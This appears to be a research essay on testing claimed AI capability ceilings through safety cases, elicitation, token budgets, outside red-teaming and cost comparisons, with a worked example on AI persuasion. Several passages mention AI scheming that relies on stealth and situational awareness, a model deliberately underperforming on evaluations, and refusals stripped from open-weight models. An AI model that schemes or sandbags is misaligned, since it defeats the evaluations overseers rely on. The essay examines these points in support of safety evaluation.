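The part of a claimed ceiling that needs the most care is the range of methods it covers. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the conclusions of a panel of 12 experts that Stanford University convened to assess the state of AI. The panel thinks scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the largest models costs too much. It is claiming a limit only on scaling, since it expects developers to turn to other methods, such as better algorithms and models that are smaller or reason for longer.

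### Step 2: Show that the level is below the danger threshold

Engineers in other industries already make arguments of this kind, called safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). One type of safety case for AI rests on inability, the claim that the system couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts this with a control argument, in which the system could cause harm but restrictions prevent it from doing so, and a trustworthiness argument, in which people have grounds to trust it not to.

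The claim that a capability ceiling protects against catastrophe is an inability argument about every system that anyone will build. It has the same weak points as an inability argument about a single model, and its wider scope makes it much harder to establish.

One weak point in the case for a ceiling is an overlooked route to the harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examined an argument that an AI can't cause harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) unless it has stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). The argument didn't prove that every route to harm requires both. The full safety case, for an example company called RobotCorp, closed this gap by considering each route separately and adding controls.

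Anyone who relies on a ceiling has to do the same for each catastrophe. The judgement claim above would fail this test for cyberattacks, because an AI can find and exploit software flaws without being able to design a good evaluation. A ceiling on that kind of judgement might slow automated AI research, but it would not reduce the existing danger from cyberattacks.

Another mistake is to treat a system's unwillingness to cause harm as inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example argument that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, supported by evidence that its training makes it refuse harmful requests. Refusals show little about what a system can do, since users can remove them from an open-weight model.

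Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a ceiling exists, and 80 per cent sure that it is low enough to prevent catastrophe if it exists, should be only 72 per cent sure of protection, because the two probabilities multiply.

### Step 3: Rule out false ceilings

Faulty questions can hold scores down, as the SWE-bench audit showed, and so can tests that are too easy. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of short cyber tasks. The longest takes a person 12 hours, so the set can't show how either model would do on longer tasks.

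Weak elicitation is harder to detect. Several studies have measured how much more a finished model can do with better support. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published improvements and converted each into the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect. METR (2024) studied post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, using agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens an agent could use before the test ended.

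| What changed | Measured by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and supporting software | Davidson and colleagues | Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, some more than 20-fold |
| OpenAI's own post-training | METR | Success rose by 26 percentage points, about as much as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| METR's further changes to prompts and tools | METR | Smaller gains, not statistically significant |
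| Budget for cyber tasks, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | AISI | Longest time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Budget for software tasks, from 1 million to 10 million tokens | AISI | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Budget for HealthBench, a test on medical questions | AISI | Every model levelled off within its usual budget |

These gains are cheap, and large compared with the pace of progress. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a fivefold gain equals a little over a year's growth. The change from 2 hours to 14 equals about 13 months of progress at the rate AISI had measured earlier, when horizons on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to use such improvements typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

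A small token budget can also make a curve level off. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Avoiding this false ceiling is inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

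Some rows in the table show little or no gain from extra effort. METR could add little after OpenAI had trained its model competently, and extra tokens did not help with HealthBench. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flat curve can mean either that more compute doesn't help or that the rules of the test impose the limit. AISI addresses this by raising the budget until the model stops reaching harder tasks, but the result applies only to the models tested. Bigger budgets rarely helped in cyber tasks until late 2025, because models lost track of long jobs. Then a new generation productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed.

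A model may also underperform on purpose, a possibility that METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) considered for GPT-5 and judged unlikely.

### Step 4: Raise the inputs one at a time, and publish predictions first

If the level still holds after step 3, researchers can increase compute, data and supporting software separately to help identify what kind of ceiling it is. If scores rise with more data, for example, it was a resource ceiling, which money or time may remove. If they rise only when researchers train the model in a new way, the ceiling was method-bound.

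Training deserves special attention because it can either make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do or let it do something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws this distinction. A rise in success rate from 40 to 80 per cent on tasks the model sometimes solved is consistent with a ceiling on the hardest task it can solve, but a first success on a harder task is not.

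*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a limit that held in one such test, which compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models. Where performance had been rising, post-training improved an agreement score by about 0.035. Where performance had levelled off, it added only 0.008, and the confidence interval included zero. This is modest evidence that the limit is real, because post-training should have raised a ceiling caused by its absence. Tools or a different method might still raise it.

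Before each increase, both those who believe in the ceiling and those who doubt it should publish the probabilities they assign to different ranges of scores. This makes it harder for either side to explain the result away, and the two forecasts give the likelihood ratio. If believers gave a 90 per cent chance that the score would stay below 30 and doubters gave it 20 per cent, a score of 25 would favour the ceiling by a ratio of 4.5.

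Cotra did something similar with her January forecast of METR's time horizons. Her median for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. Because the range was public and had a date, she could say by March that it was too low.

### Step 5: Pay independent teams to break the claim

A developer's test shows what a model did with the developer's prompts, software and budget. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that outsiders with better software, more compute or different intuitions can get more out of the same model, so developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions.

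Outside help can be cheap. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened two hacking competitions to teams that used AI, with prizes totalling $7,500. The AI teams finished in the top 5 per cent of a field of 400 and the top 10 per cent of a field of 8,000. Some earlier evaluations had greatly underestimated what the models could do.

A prize of that size is enough to expose poor elicitation, but if nobody won it, that would be little evidence of what a company could achieve with a billion dollars. A test of a ceiling needs prizes large enough to justify months of work. It also needs some teams that use a different method from the one that stalled, because a hundred teams writing better prompts for one model test only that model. For biological weapons and other dangerous abilities, the organisers would have to set harmless stand-in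 tasks, because otherwise the prize would pay people to develop those abilities.

It is better for teams to work hard on a few tasks than to attempt hundreds. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that finding the most an agent can do means helping it past incidental failures, such as a broken web page. Doing this by hand is practical for a few tasks but not for hundreds.

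### Step 6: Look for a mechanism

Repeated failure shows that something hasn't worked so far, but to say it won't work in future, one needs an explanation of why progress stops at that level. Landauer's limit has one, since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit follows from thermodynamics. The early explanation for why transformers couldn't multiply large numbers was less secure, and researchers later overcame the difficulty by changing how they trained the models and presented the digits.

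A mechanism is most convincing if someone uses it to predict the ceiling's level in advance. Suppose someone uses a theory to predict which of ten equally likely levels scores will stop at, and they then stop exactly there. Assume this had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the theory is right. Without a ceiling, scores would stall only 5 per cent of the time, and only one in ten of those stalls would be at the predicted level. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/(0.05 × 0.1), or 180, which would raise someone's confidence from 10 per cent to 95.

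The best candidate in 2026 for a mechanism behind a ceiling is the slow feedback discussed earlier, which holds back reinforcement learning wherever a computer can't check the answer at once. If this is the mechanism, models should be strong at coding and mathematics but weak at judgement. METR's November results fit, because the models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AISI's results fit too, because extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work.

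But people also have to learn judgement from slow feedback, and they manage it. The mechanism therefore explains why progress might be slow, or why one kind of training might stop working, but it gives no reason to expect every method to fail.

### Step 7: Decide in advance what would withdraw the claim

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of a system's development until the system goes out of service. The case for relying on a claimed ceiling needs the same updating, and it should list the signs that would end that reliance. These might include one verified success above the ceiling, a new training method that improves related abilities, or a large fall in the cost of each attempt.

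People who claim a ceiling should decide which results would refute it before the data arrive, because the same data can support opposite conclusions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to calculate that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, a thirty-third of what estimates based on benchmarks imply. Suppose someone had claimed in March that AI was levelling off on messy real work. The claim would have failed if the agreed refutation was a doubling of the first figure, but survived if it was an 80 per cent success rate on one-hour tasks.

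The signs also have to appear early enough to leave time to act. In 2024, METR recommended a safety margin to allow for abilities that later post-training or outside actors might unlock. A logistic curve would give only a few months' notice, so a sign placed exactly at the danger threshold would come too late.

A company would find it hard to withdraw the claim. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If so, a company that loses its inability argument has nothing to replace it with and will be tempted to keep using it. Outsiders should therefore decide whether there is a sign that the claim no longer holds. They could naturally check at the start of a large training run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases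 for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, though it described full safety cases as a goal to work towards.

### Which mistake costs more

Someone who trusts a false ceiling may neglect precautions and suffer a catastrophe. Someone who ignores a real one pays for precautions that weren't needed. If q is the probability that the ceiling is real and low enough, P the yearly cost of unnecessary precautions and H the expected yearly harm from neglecting necessary ones, trusting the ceiling is the cheaper choice only if

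q > H/(H + P)

Suppose precautions cost $20 billion a year, and going without them adds one percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, close to some estimates of the economic damage from COVID-19. Then H is $100 billion and q has to be above 83 per cent. For a catastrophe ten times as costly, q has to be above 98 per cent. If precautions cost $100 billion a year, 50 per cent would be enough for the smaller catastrophe. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a government can cancel unnecessary precautions the next year but nobody can reverse an extinction, which is a reason to require a higher q than the formula gives.

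If the ceiling is real, a ban on building more capable models sacrifices little, because nobody could build them anyway. The ban might still block useful improvements in other abilities, and the safety researchers could have been doing other work. Safeguards for existing models are useful even if the ceiling is real, because those models can already help attackers.

For investors, by contrast, ignoring a real ceiling could be enormously expensive. In Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Yoshua Bengio warns of "a real [financial] crash" if AI hits an unforeseen difficulty, because investors have put in trillions of dollars expecting steady progress. He considers that outcome possible but unlikely. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel found that Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 per cent of the US stock market's gains in 2025 and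 that AI "is not yet paying its way". A pension fund can limit its AI holdings in case progress stalls, while a government prepares for the possibility that it doesn't.

Westover compares waiting for danger before slowing down to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is can't be sure how quickly the brakes will work. People who rely on a ceiling are in a worse position if they are wrong about it, because they had no plan to slow down.

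### The procedure applied to persuasion

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. This is a good claim to test because it applies to AI in general, specifies a level of ability and comes with a reason.

The claim needs tightening at step 1. The essay describes its predictions as a median outcome without giving probabilities, and the claim has no end date. It also has to specify whether the AI may work faster than people, because speed decided the result in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI beat coached debaters at its own speed and only tied with them at human speed. An attacker would use the full speed, so a test of safety has to allow it. A usable version would be that before 2031, no AI working at any speed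 will persuade more people to make a costly mistake than a team of trained humans given the same number of hours.

The claim already has problems at step 2, because cyberattacks and biological weapons don't depend on superhuman persuasion, and an AI that sought power could make up for limited persuasive skill by having more conversations. The ceiling would offer real protection only against plans that depend on persuading one well-guarded person.

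Step 3 shows how little anyone has tested. Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers out of their savings, so the experiments have measured persuasion with opinions and small gifts to charity. The lack of evidence that AI can persuade people to harm themselves may be due to this restriction.

For step 4, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured the effects of pre-training compute and persuasion training separately. AI became more persuasive as pre-training compute increased, and persuasion training could increase the effect substantially. Neither result suggests that AI had reached a limit, though both concern political opinions.

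Nobody has carried out step 5. Hackenburg and colleagues offered large prizes to the human persuaders, which tests how persuasive people can get. A test of a ceiling would instead reward teams for making the AI more persuasive, and would need strict limits on what the teams could ask volunteers to do.

The mechanism proposed at step 6 is that human judgement is already close to the best possible, but the experiments suggest that AI's advantage comes from the quantity of information it provides. How fast people read may therefore limit what the AI can achieve in a single conversation, since its usual message takes most people over a minute to read. But that limit would be above the level of the best human persuaders, and it wouldn't restrict the number of conversations.

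The signs for step 7 are fairly easy to choose. One would be a trial, with predictions published beforehand, in which AI beat trained people at obtaining something costly. Another would be police records showing that automated frauds take more money per victim than frauds run by people.
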